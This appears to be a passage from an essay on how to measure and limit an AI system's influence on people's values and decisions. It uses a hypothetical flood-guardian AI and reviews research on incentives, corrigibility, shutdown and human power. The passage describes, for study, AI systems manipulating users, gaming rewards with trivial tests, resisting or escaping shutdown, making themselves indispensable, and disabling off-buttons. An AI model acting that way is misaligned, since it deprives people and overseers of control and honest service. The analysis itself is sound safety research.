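All of these definitions follow one person, or treat a group as if it were one person. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) builds on Kanwal and Tran's work with a model of a population in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. At each step, a person's values *V* change through random exploration and through pulls towards the average values of the person's neighbours, the assistant's record *M* of the person's past values, and the values *E* that best fit current conditions. The assistant's contribution to the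 change is $\alpha(M - V)$, where α is the strength of its pull.

This assistant has no opinions, but it slows changes in people's values. Suppose conditions change so that the best-fitting value moves from 0 to 1, and a person at 0 closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month. Leaving out neighbours and chance, the person reaches 0.19 after two months without an assistant. With an assistant at α = 0.3, they reach only 0.16, because the record still reflects their earlier values. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a strong pull of this kind can lock whole groups into values that no longer suit their circumstances. This pull counts as influence by the 2024 definition, even though the assistant only follows what its user used to want.

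Even if one person's assistant does nothing, their friends' assistants still influence them through conversations with those friends, so an inaction baseline for one person includes the effects of everyone else's AI. To measure a guardian's full influence on the levee vote, auditors would have to imagine it silent in every town at once. If they checked only what it said to the council, they would miss any influence it could have on councillors by talking to their relatives elsewhere, even in towns with no levee vote.

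## Influence as a side effect and influence as a means

Carroll and colleagues count any departure from the natural evolution as influence, even if the AI gains nothing from it. Researchers at DeepMind and the University of Oxford instead wanted to build AI systems that gain nothing by changing people, so that any influence is a side effect and never a means. If this worked for a guardian, nobody would have to measure how much it had influenced each vote, and the non-interference clause might not need a baseline.

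### Paths from a decision to a reward

The researchers' main tool is the causal influence diagram, which draws a decision problem as boxes joined by arrows. One box is the AI's decision, another is its reward, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give the example of a system that chooses posts for a user and earns a point for every click:

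$$\text{posts shown} \rightarrow \text{user's opinions} \rightarrow \text{clicks}$$

A second arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because a post can attract a click without changing anybody's mind. The designers are happy with that arrow but worry about the path through the user's opinions, since the system could get more clicks by stirring up emotions.

An AI has an instrumental control incentive over a variable *X* if controlling *X* is a way of changing its reward. Let *U* be the total reward, and let $U_{X_d}$ be the reward the AI would get if it acted as usual but *X* turned out as some other decision *d* would have made it. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is a *d* such that

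$$\mathbb{E}[U_{X_d}] \neq \mathbb{E}[U]$$

Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through *X* to the reward. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who wants good test results and is deciding whether to put her lecture online. She has a control incentive over attendance, which depends on her decision and affects the results. She has none over student illness, which her decision can't change, or over the lecture hall's heating bill, which an online lecture might lower but which doesn't affect the results.

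The test needs only the arrows, so it can't tell a strong incentive from a weak one. It also ignores side effects by design. Even if *X* changed in the same way under every optimal policy, there would be no control incentive if *X* had no effect on the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates control incentives from intentions, which concern why an agent chose its policy. An agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome helps it earn its reward, so an intended outcome must also lie on a path from decision to reward.

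To remove the incentive, Everitt and colleagues cut the arrow from the changed opinions to the reward. The system is then rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, rather than for real clicks. A reader's comment under Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) shows how this can help. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one they don't click. They click on each cat post with probability 0.5 and on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but once they have read one panda post, they click on every later one.

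Five cat posts get 0.5 + 0.5² + … + 0.5⁵, or about 0.97 clicks on average, while five panda posts get 5 × 0.4 = 2.0, so an ordinary system shows pandas. The modified system leaves out the change of heart and values the panda posts at 0.4 + 0.4² + … + 0.4⁵, or about 0.66, so it shows cats.

### Rewards computed as if nothing had changed

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turned this remedy into a general method. They call part of the world delicate if it is both subtle (hard to write a reward for) and manipulable (easy to make worse through deliberate action). Political beliefs are an example. Designers may be unable to rank them from good to bad, and it may be unethical to try. A council's opinion of levees seems delicate for the same reason.

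The designer separates the delicate state *Z* from everything else and chooses a default action $\bar{a}$. An ordinary agent values an action *a* by the reward it expects when *Z* responds to that action. With a path-specific objective, the agent values *a* as if *Z* had evolved under the default action:

$$\text{ordinary: } \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_a)] \qquad \text{path-specific: } \mathbb{E}[U(a, Z_{\bar{a}})]$$

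Everything outside the delicate state still responds to *a*, so the agent can go on planning and doing useful work.

The simplest example is an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, next to a river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Earns 1, and the trip ends | Earns 1, and the trip ends |
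| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Earns 10, and the trip ends |
| Push | Earns 0, and the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 0 + 10 = 10. If the designers instead treat the person's position as delicate, they compute rewards as if the person stayed on the path. The short path is then never worthwhile and a push only delays the trip, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. The designers wanted this nine-point drop because the reward never covered the person's interest in staying dry. They could have added a penalty of 11 for pushing, but only because they had anticipated the push.

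The agent can still benefit if the person falls in for some other reason. When Farquhar and colleagues made it act at random one time in ten, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then took the short path on purpose, and its average score rose to 1.43. They regard this flexibility as an advantage, and it probably is when only an ice cream is at stake. But a guardian with the same objective could swing a vote by accident and then make full use of the result.

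The method also depends heavily on the default. Suppose the default policy chose among the three actions at random. After one step, the person would be in the river with probability 1/3. An agent that planned one step ahead would value waiting at

$$\tfrac{1}{3} \times 10 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = 4$$

which is better than taking the long path at once. Pushing has the same value of 4, because the calculation ignores what the push does to the person. The agent would therefore have no reason to prefer waiting to pushing. A default that sometimes does harm lets the agent plan on that harm, as if someone else were going to cause it.

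### Tastes that drift without a push

Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated recommender from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. The system shows articles to a sample of users and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click return more often, and users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. At intervals, copies of the most successful systems replace the least successful, which favours any system that has made its users easier to predict.

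The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, since a site may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. They computed the score that decides which systems survive in three ways:

| Baseline | Preferences used to compute the score |
|---|---|
| Policy | Those that random recommendations would have produced |
| State | Those that follow from an assumed rule, by which each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step |
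| Fixed | Those that users had at the start |

In 100 runs of each version, all three baselines slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy. The policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as intended.

But preferences drifted even when the system made random recommendations and learned nothing, as they did under the random feed in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. An accurate system shows the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift even if the system gains nothing from it. Krueger and colleagues' proposed remedy, moving each system to a different group of users at every step, slowed learning and drift at first, but the systems eventually became more accurate and so caused more drift.

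Krueger and colleagues also distinguish changes in what users like from changes in who the users are. An outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may drive moderate readers away without changing anyone's mind. A guardian could change a town's vote in the same way if its protection attracted residents who didn't mind living beside a river. Treating opinions as delicate would not remove an incentive to attract such people.

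All of this happened in a simulation, so the designers could calculate how preferences would have evolved under the default. Outside a simulation, experiments generally can't establish these path-specific effects beyond a single time step without further assumptions. No one can observe a town where the flood defences respond to the guardian's actual actions while the council's opinions develop as if the guardian had followed the default.

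### When unintended influence is harmless

Removing the incentive makes an agent safe only if its unintended influence does no harm. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state stable if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. Similarly, a website that makes you type "Delete my_repo" before it erases your files protects you from deleting them by accident, but not from someone who wants to delete them.

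Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences already pull them in different directions. That is plausible where the influences are many and roughly balanced, but less so in a town whose only adviser on floods is a guardian. Proving that a system is stable is an open problem, though a single example can show that one is unstable. They also describe a case in which removing the incentive would achieve little. If the articles that most interest a user would also radicalize him, a system that only tries to interest him will radicalize him anyway.

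Armstrong and Gorman found a related problem in the calculation itself. In their example, a game company's AI chooses opponents for new players and earns more when the new players buy expensive weapons. A newcomer who loses to a strong player with a flashy mace comes to overrate maces and learns how to fight with one. The designers tell the AI to predict purchases as if the newcomer had gained the skill but kept their earlier opinion of the weapons.

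The AI has never seen a player with the new skill and the old opinion, because the two always change together. It could fit all its data by assuming that skill with a mace leads people to buy one. It would then keep sending newcomers to be beaten by players with maces, as if the designers had changed nothing. In a reply under the post, the researchers behind the incentive test agreed that an AI with no control incentive over a variable may still influence it as a side effect. Someone replied that the problem is more dangerous than that, because the AI can learn to behave as if it were manipulating people on purpose. Similarly, a guardian's answer about flood risk would change both what the council knows and how much it trusts the guardian, and it would be hard to change one while holding the other fixed.

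People can also lose influence without anyone intending it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that companies, states and individuals each have their own reasons to hand more of their affairs to AI systems, and that the resulting harm doesn't require the AI to scheme.

### A guardian that does not aim at the vote

In the levee example, a path runs from the guardian's words through the council's opinions to the levee. The path continues to the guardian's reward if the guardian's builders reward or penalize something the levee affects. Suppose they deduct 10 points for each rescue, to reduce wear on the boats, and a levee would hold back a serious flood that is coming. The guardian's expected loss is then 10 points times the probability that the council doesn't build the levee.

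| What the guardian does | Probability of a levee | Expected score, ordinary guardian | Expected score, path-specific with silence as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps silent | 0.40 | −6 | −6 |
| Answers the question | 0.60 | −4 | −6 |
| Gives a frightening speech | 0.95 | −0.5 | −6 |

An ordinary guardian gives the speech. The modified guardian neither gains nor loses by giving it, so it has no reason to avoid frightening the council. If a loud warning would help to clear a campsite upriver, the modified guardian would issue it regardless of the effect on the vote. This indifference could conceal a guardian that wanted to influence votes for reasons its builders hadn't planned. Whenever several ways of clearing the campsite were equally good, it could choose the one that moved the council in the direction it preferred.

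The fall from 0.90 to 0.40 doesn't appear in the table. The guardian didn't choose to exist, so no arrow leads from its decisions to that fall, and the path test detects no incentive. That correctly describes the guardian's aims, since it wasn't trying to stop the levee. But the town's flood planning is unstable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, because the guardian's mere presence more than halves the chance of a levee. This leaves the shops and cellars more likely to flood, whether or not anyone intended it.

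The guardian's builders did choose to create it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that the law could attribute incentives and intentions to an AI by looking at its designers, its product, its users or its foreseeable effects. If a company charged every town that relied on its guardian, a path would run from the company's decision to deploy the guardian, through the towns' reliance, to the company's income. An auditor who drew only the guardian's own diagram would miss that path. If foreseeable effects were enough to attribute intentions, a guardian that could predict the fall to 0.40 might also count as intending it.

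The reward now depends on a baseline too, because computing it requires someone to specify what the council would think under the default action. If the default is silence, the guardian treats 0.40 as the natural state of opinion. The designers could use a state baseline instead and write in 0.90, the figure for a town that never had a guardian, but the guardian would then also plan as if it were in that town. Suppose buying extra boats loses 1 point but saves 4 if there is no levee. The real chance of no levee is 0.60 if the guardian keeps silent, so the expected saving is 2.4 points and it should buy the boats. With 0.90 written in, the guardian would put the chance at only 0.10 and the expected saving at 0.4 points. It wouldn't buy the boats before the vote, and the town might have too few when the flood came.

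### Later attempts to remove the incentive

Language models have made the problem more practical, because companies often train them on users' reactions. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that training an empathetic model for user satisfaction makes it more likely to endorse what users did, including users who were at fault, although it can still tell them apart from those who were not. It also cites a 2025 finding by Williams and colleagues that models trained on user feedback learn to target susceptible users when they can recognize them.

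A stated goal explains only part of such behaviour. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation in long conversations, instructed models to pursue goals such as steering the user towards an option or making the user more dependent. DeepSeek-V3.2 changed its manipulation strategies substantially, while GPT-5.4's overall manipulation score hardly changed. Manipulation also occurred without any such instruction, so removing a goal from the instructions may not stop it.

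Training offers more control than instructions do. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a method in which the AI maximizes only the reward for its current step. An overseer supplies the foresight by adding reward for actions that look useful for the future, without waiting to see how they turn out. Using the path test, the researchers proved that such an agent has a control incentive over only the current state and reward. An ordinary agent also has a control incentive over later states and rewards.

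In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning points if the program passed. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so its measured reward was high but its programs did badly on better tests. With the new method, it earned less reward but wrote better programs. A guardian trained this way would have no incentive to spend ten years making a town dependent on it to make its later work easier. It would still have an incentive to please whoever approves today's action, and the researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent flattery within a single step. The overseer's approval is also an estimate of how much an action improves future prospects, so the overseer must have some alternative in mind to compare it with.

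*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) applies a similar idea to an agent's incentive to resist updates or shutdown. It lets the agent reject updates, then values each action as if the agent had rejected them, with a small bonus for accepting. The agent therefore gains nothing by resisting an update or shutdown. This would help a town that couldn't otherwise tell whether its guardian would let itself be switched off, but it doesn't change how much the town relies on the guardian.

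An auditor who uses the path test also has to decide what counts as one agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) examines a common design with two parts, a critic that predicts rewards and an actor that chooses actions the critic rates highly. The path test finds no incentive to manipulate the world when it is applied to each part separately, but it does find one when the system is treated as a single agent. A guardian could similarly consist of a forecaster that only predicts votes and a planner that only follows the forecasts. Each part could then pass the audit even though the guardian as a whole would fail it.

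In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose an AI system whose predictive component is meant to have no goals. This predictor learns from a fixed set of data and never receives a reward based on what its answers bring about. They call it disinterested because it has no stake in the outcome. They argue that this training is unlikely to make the predictor dangerous, since serious harm would require many coordinated errors that nothing in the training rewards. The argument rests on assumptions about training, and it doesn't cover honest mistakes or people who misuse the predictions.

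A disinterested predictor can still change events when people hear its forecasts. An earlier paper on the same design, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), suggests asking the predictor what would happen if its output had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it at once. For the levee, the predictor would answer 0.40, because deleting the answer leaves the guardian in place.

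The 2026 design adds a guardrail that compares the risk of harm from giving an answer with the risk from withholding it. If *p* is the probability of harm after an answer and $p_0$ the probability after abstention, the system stays silent when

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} > \alpha$$

where α is a threshold the designers choose. Bengio and colleagues have far worse harms in mind than a missing levee, but the levee figures show how much depends on $p_0$. The probability of no levee is 0.40 after an answer and 0.60 after silence. The left-hand side is then −0.81, so the guardrail lets the answer through. If $p_0$ came from a town that never had a guardian, it would be 0.10 and the left-hand side 1.79. With α set to 1, the guardrail would block the answer. By that comparison silence scores 2.60, which is worse, yet silence is what the guardrail produces whenever it blocks an answer.

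## The AI never switched on

In the levee example, the guardrail's result depended on whether the comparison world had a silent guardian or no guardian. A world without a guardian is the natural baseline for a town deciding whether it wants one. In 2020 Alexander Turner, who had earlier worked on the attainable utility penalty, proposed a test that uses this baseline. He called an AI non-obstructive if people can get what they want at least as well with the AI on as they could if nobody had ever activated it. This must hold for every goal in a chosen set, including goals that people don't hold now but might have held.

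### What people could attain

Let *P* be a goal, written as a function that gives each possible outcome a payoff, and let *S* be the chosen set of goals. An AI is non-obstructive with respect to *S* if

$$V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{on} \mid \pi_{AI}) \;\geq\; V_P^{\text{pol}(P)}(\text{off} \mid \pi_{AI}) \quad \text{for every } P \in S$$

Here pol(*P*), the human policy, is the plan people would follow if *P* were their goal. If *P* is to paint walls blue, pol(*P*) is their best plan for doing so, and its steps may depend on whether the AI is on. The AI's behaviour is $\pi_{AI}$, and *V* is the payoff people can expect, judged by *P*. Turner would allow a tiny loss, and he meant the comparison to cover a limited period, such as a year.

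Turner illustrated the test with a small game. If people leave the AI off, they can choose between donuts and dogs. If they turn it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs. An AI that always picks pancakes obstructs everyone who would rather have a dog, and one that always picks dogs obstructs people who prefer donuts. To avoid obstructing anyone, the AI has to base its choice on what people want. Turner applied the same idea to manipulation. If a shopper who asks an AI for advice would end up with blue shoes no matter what she wanted at first, the AI has probably manipulated her.

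The inequality compares what people can attain, not what they decide. The guardian's presence lowers the probability of a levee from 0.90 to 0.40, but this isn't obstruction if a council that wanted a levee could build one just as easily. The guardian could also campaign before the vote and pass the test, provided nobody with a goal in the set ended up with less of what they wanted. The test can still detect a veto that nobody has triggered, because people who wanted to dismantle the flood defences would attain less with the guardian on.

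Suppose a community values either only its safety or only its self-reliance. The payoffs are invented and can be compared only within a row.

| What the community values | Attainable without the guardian | Attainable with the guardian | Is the guardian non-obstructive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4 | 9 | Yes |
| Self-reliance | 8 | 5 | No |

The self-reliant community wants to handle floods itself. The guardian rescues people whether or not they ask, so volunteers stop coming to drills. The guardian fails the test if the set of goals includes both self-reliance and safety, even if every resident actually values safety.

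If the community could dismiss the guardian on its first day, the 5 would be close to 8. Turner used this to explain why people want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them and they don't manipulate people. Nobody can describe human goals well enough to program them into an AI, but a correctable AI is compatible with many goals. Corrigibility is still different from not obstructing people. An AI that hid somewhere and replaced the little energy it used would obstruct nobody, although nobody could correct it. Even if an AI accepted every correction, it could still obstruct people by acting too fast for them to correct it.

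### Advice with a small cost

A critic pointed out that the test can forbid useful advice. Suppose the council doesn't yet know whether it cares more about the shops or the harvest, and both goals seem to call for a levee at the market square. That levee would achieve 100 percent of what the council could attain for the shops, but only 40 percent for the harvest. The guardian knows of a site upriver that would achieve 99 percent for each. If the guardian mentions this site, the council will choose it because it is safer. A council that really cared about the shops would then get 99 percent instead of 100, so the strict inequality requires the guardian not to mention the site.

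Turner suggested allowing a small margin, and the critic agreed that this would deal with the likely cases. For example, the AI might have to leave people with at least 98 percent of what they could attain without it, for every goal. A margin would also help if people without the AI would rush into something they later regretted. The strict test would require the AI to serve that hasty goal at least as well as the rush would have, which might mean making the result permanent before people could change their minds. A long period of reflection would probably reduce what people could attain by less than 2 percent, which the margin would allow.

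The critic could not say how large the margin should be in general. Auditors would also need to keep the original baseline, as with the weekly notes on the river, because losing 2 percent a year for twenty years would leave people with about two thirds of what they could once attain.

A deeper disagreement concerned the human policy. If the calculation assumes that people pursue their goals competently, an AI can pass by creating a world where competent people do well but one mistake ruins everybody. If the calculation includes people's real mistakes, those mistakes also lower the payoffs in the world without the AI, which gives the AI a lower baseline to beat. The critic considered a baseline in which people have no AI but know everything it knows, so that the AI would gain nothing by hiding information. But this would again assume that people are more competent than they are.

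Turner replied that he meant non-obstruction as a way to think about what people want from corrigibility, not as a rule for an AI to follow. He conceded that the comparison is extremely hard to compute because nobody can work out what people would do for every possible goal. This reasonably defends the concept, but it doesn't help an auditor decide whether a guardian has broken the non-interference clause.

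Someone also has to choose the set of goals. Turner left out silly ones, such as the goal that nobody ever activates an AI, because activating any AI defeats it. A guardian obstructs would-be invaders on purpose, so its builders would have to leave out conquest too. Self-reliance is harder to classify, because a community's wish to manage without a machine's help is reasonable but close to the goal Turner excluded. If self-reliance is left out, the guardian in the table passes. A guardian that advised on the list could therefore improve its result by recommending that the town leave out the goals it obstructs.

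### Shutdown as the comparison

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, formalised the test with a different baseline. They compared an AI that keeps running with the same AI after a shutdown, which people can at least attempt. In their model, the AI acts, a person decides whether to request a shutdown, and the AI then either stops or carries on. *U* is the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep its user talking for as long as possible. It might manipulate the user into staying, or open a new chat window after the user asks it to stop.

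They defined three conditions. An AI is obedient if it would certainly shut down whenever the person requested it, including in situations where the person doesn't in fact make the request. A person is vigilant if they request a shutdown whenever carrying on looks worse, given what they know:

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{what they know}] < \mathbb{E}[U_{\text{shutdown}} \mid \text{what they know}] \;\Rightarrow\; \text{they request a shutdown}$$

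Vigilance is a property of the person, but an AI can undermine it by deceiving or distracting them. Finally, an AI is cautious if shutting it down would leave the person at or above the neutral level on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{shutdown}}] \geq 0$$

An AI that is obedient and cautious and keeps the person vigilant is guaranteed to leave them at or above zero on average. Nayebi later proved that corrigibility and net benefit are logically independent in general, so an assistant can respond to every correction and still do more harm than good. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the person asking for a shutdown at the right times.

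Carey and Everitt's main theorem covers changes in a person's values and in when they request a shutdown. The theorem includes only changes that preserve vigilance, since an obedient AI can't protect someone who starts to dislike it but stops paying attention. They proved that an AI does at least as well as shutdown after every such change if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. This partly confirmed Michael Dennis's conjecture, made in a comment to Turner, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive.

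The intuition for one direction of the proof is that a vigilant person stops an obedient AI whenever carrying on looks worse than stopping, so on average they do at least as well as with a shutdown. For the other direction, suppose that in some situation the AI would disobey or the person would fail to ask it to stop. We can then invent values that make that situation as bad as we like, and a person with those values does worse with the AI than with a shutdown.

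Knowing what people want isn't enough for an AI to pass. One version of the chatbot manipulates its user into asking for the opposite of what they want, then does the opposite of what they ask. The two reversals cancel out, so it shuts down exactly when it should. But if the user's only wish were for the chatbot to obey, this chatbot would give them a utility of −1, compared with 0 for shutdown.

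Removing the AI's incentive to influence the shutdown request isn't always enough either. Carey and Everitt constructed a case in which an AI indifferent to the request manipulates the person anyway, because it earns a reward for the manipulation itself. The person then sometimes doesn't request a shutdown they would have wanted.

For a guardian, the most important gap is that the theorem doesn't require caution. An AI can make itself so indispensable that shutting it down would be a disaster, so a vigilant person will let it run. Suppose that after twenty years the self-reliant community could attain only 4 if it shut the guardian down, because nobody remembers how to run a flood drill. The guardian now offers 5, so it passes the shutdown test. It still fails Turner's test, because the community could have attained 8 if nobody had ever activated the guardian.

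Requiring caution would fix this only if someone chose the right neutral level. If 0 stands for what the community could have attained had it never had a guardian, shutdown leaves it 4 points short and the guardian isn't cautious. If 0 stands for bare survival, the guardian may well be cautious. Choosing the zero therefore raises the question of whether to compare against a world without the AI.

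Even together, the three conditions would not enforce a non-interference clause. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that an AI could still influence people's moods, preferences or instructions about anything other than shutdown, if it did enough good to outweigh the harm. For example, it might cure cancer but also manipulate people into giving it more computing power. Similarly, a guardian that saved forty lives could manipulate the levee vote, and a vigilant council might still have good reason to keep it running.

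Shutdown is also hard to define for an advanced system. Cutting the power could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and pointless if it has handed its work to other AIs. Carey and Everitt write that the AI would ideally stop influencing the world and responsibly return control to the user. A guardian that returns the keys to the pumping station can't undo the town's twenty years of reliance on the guardian. A field experiment on a social media feed tested a related question, whether removing an algorithm restores people's earlier attitudes.

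### Which world without the guardian?

Turner's "off" is clearest on the day people decide whether to activate the AI. Decades later, it could mean that nobody ever invented the guardian, that its builders finished it but never deployed it, or that another AI took its place. The table extends the fictional community example to these three cases and to a shutdown after twenty years.

| Comparison world | Attainable safety | Attainable self-reliance | Goals the guardian obstructs |
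|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever invented it | 4 | 8 | Self-reliance |
| Its builders never deployed it | 3 | 7 | Self-reliance |
| A careless rival runs instead | 2 | 1 | None |
| Its operators shut it down after twenty years | 3 | 4 | None |

With the actual guardian, the community can attain 9 for safety and 5 for self-reliance. If the builders had kept a finished guardian in storage, people might have trained less because they expected someone to switch it on in an emergency. Safety and self-reliance would then both be a little lower than if nobody had invented the guardian. That expectation would also affect the levee vote. If the council in that world built the levee with probability 0.70, the active guardian's silence would have an influence of −0.30 relative to that world, rather than the −0.50 measured relative to a world that never had a guardian.

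The most serious objection to this baseline is that people who leave one AI off may switch on another, perhaps a catastrophic one. If the second AI would destroy the world, almost anything the first one does counts as non-obstructive, including destroying the world. The comparison can also be circular. People whose AI fails to start may restart it or build a near copy, so the world without the AI contains practically the same AI.

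Turner thought these were silly baselines for his purpose. He asked what people could reasonably achieve by their own efforts, and suggested limiting the comparison to about a month to exclude rival AIs. The critic doubted that a world without any powerful competitor could be defined cleanly, since humans who improved and connected their own minds might become such a competitor. A month also seems too short to measure a guardian's influence, because the river may not flood in that month and nobody would have time to forget how to run the pumps.

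The rival is probably the right baseline for deciding whether to activate a guardian, because a town that refuses one will get whatever replaces it. It is a poor baseline for a rule the guardian must follow every day. The guardian's builders could excuse almost any interference by pointing to a worse competitor, and a guardian seeking more freedom would have a reason to help that competitor survive. A good rival is also a problem, because if another company's guardian would have rescued everyone too, the council might still have built the levee with probability 0.40, and the measured influence of the actual guardian's silence would be zero.

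For a clause that protects the town's own decisions, the better comparison is with a world in which nobody invented a guardian. A comparison with a world that had another machine instead would excuse any reliance that machine would also have caused. But the world without a guardian becomes harder to describe every year. After fifty years, some voters would be people the guardian had rescued, or their children, and there is no fact about how they would have voted in a world where they had drowned or never been born.

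### Measuring what people can do now

Recent work tries to measure human power more directly. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed an AI whose objective is to preserve and increase people's ability to pursue many different goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derived the measure from a list of conditions it should satisfy. For a person *h* and each possible goal *g*, let $C_h^g$ be the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. Their power is

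$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g (C_h^g)^2$$

which is measured in bits. The exponent can be any number above 1, but Heitzig and Potham consider 2 a natural choice. Someone who can reliably choose between *k* outcomes has $\log_2 k$ bits.

Ignoring delay, a council that can reliably get either a levee or no levee has one bit of power over the outcome. If the guardian would overturn half of all votes to build, the council has $\log_2(1 + 0.5^2)$, or about 0.32 bits. If the guardian would overturn all of them, the council has none. Calculating these values doesn't require imagining the town without a guardian or knowing how the council is likely to vote.

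The measure also allows the advice that Turner's strict test forbids. If the percentages for the shops and the harvest are read as probabilities, the levee at the market square gives the council $\log_2(1^2 + 0.4^2)$, or about 0.21 bits. Hearing about the site upriver raises this to $\log_2(0.99^2 + 0.99^2)$, or about 0.97 bits. A large gain for one goal can therefore outweigh a small loss for another. Trade-offs between people are more restricted. With one setting of the formula that combines individuals' power, no gain for one person can make up for another's fall from one bit to zero.

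A silent guardian takes no power from the council by this measure, since the council can still build if it wants to. The calculation uses a model of how people with a given goal behave, including how they have adapted to the AI's past actions. If a dependent town could no longer build a levee competently, its power would be lower, but we couldn't tell from the number that the guardian was the cause.

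An AI with this objective might still interfere with people's decisions. Heitzig and Potham expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another when the truth would make cooperation harder. In their model, it usually lets people pause it, but not if they depend on it too much, and in most cases it disables a button that would destroy it. They suggest making the AI assume that it might one day start acting at random or against human power, so that it has a reason to reduce people's dependence on it. These predictions come from theory and very simple models, and Heitzig and Potham left tests of the approach to later work.

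A baseline returns as soon as someone asks how much power an AI has taken away. Heitzig and Potham mention a possible rule that long-term human power must never fall below its starting value, which is the old starting-state baseline applied to people. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, instead compared an assistant with a reference assistant. They studied bystanders, people who share a space with someone else's AI. They measured a bystander's empowerment by how much information the bystander's actions carry about what happens three steps later. The loss is

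$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A)$$

where $J_B$ is the bystander's total empowerment over time, $\pi_A$ is the assistant's policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference.

The tests used 400 randomly generated five-by-five grids containing boxes and walls. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on its abilities and training objective. Both extremes came from assistants that could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The highest rate came from an assistant trained to infer its user's goal and help with it, and the lowest from one trained to maximize its user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to reduce that noise.

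They represented "no assistance" by an assistant that acts at random. Like the random feed in the recommender simulation, this differs from having no assistant, because a random assistant still moves boxes. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant never moves the box that would free them. A random assistant would presumably move it sometimes, so leaving it in place counts as disempowerment. If the baseline were no assistant at all, the bystander would stay trapped there too, and the measured loss could disappear.

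## Switching off a feed algorithm

Companies and researchers have switched social media algorithms off for some users and left them on for others, a kind of trial nobody can run on a guardian. A feed algorithm chooses which posts a user sees and in what order. The usual comparison is a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. People really use this kind of feed, unlike the random recommender in Carroll and colleagues' simulation. These trials provide the best measurements we have of a system that is already almost everywhere.

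### What a randomized trial compares

A trial uses one of Holland's two solutions to the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is to estimate an average effect. If researchers assign the feeds at random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else, so the difference between their average answers estimates the algorithm's average effect.

This works only if one person's feed doesn't affect another person's answers. Statisticians include this condition in the stable unit treatment value assumption, or SUTVA. It is reasonable for a blood pressure tablet, which affects only the person who takes it, but much less so for a social network, where users read and pass on one another's posts.

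### Facebook during the 2020 election

From 24 September to 23 December 2020, academics working with Meta gave a randomly chosen group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, while the rest kept the usual algorithm. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. Users with the chronological feed saw substantially different political content and spent less time on the platforms. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Marketplace's *Virality, algorithms and echo chambers* that people who got the chronological feed on Facebook used Instagram more. The researchers found no detectable effect on political attitudes or polarization.

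The political scientist Kevin Munger called the statistical power of this large experiment impressive, but he doubted that the results would carry over to other times. Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* raised a different problem: most people's attitudes on important subjects are fairly stable, and briefly changing one source of information while the others stay the same often has no measurable effect.

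Researchers also disagreed about what the algorithm had been doing. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the trial to make untrustworthy news less visible after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. The trial had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using other Meta data, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 percent in a period that overlapped with the trial.

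If we apply that 24 percent to the whole trial, the algorithmic feed's advantage without the emergency changes would have been

$$1 - \frac{1 - 0.409}{1 - 0.24} \approx 0.22$$

or about half of what the trial reported. This is only a rough guide, because the two studies defined untrustworthy content differently and the emergency changes didn't cover the whole trial. The criticism is strongest for the result about misinformation. It gives less reason to doubt the finding on attitudes, although the comparison was with an unusually cautious version of the algorithm.

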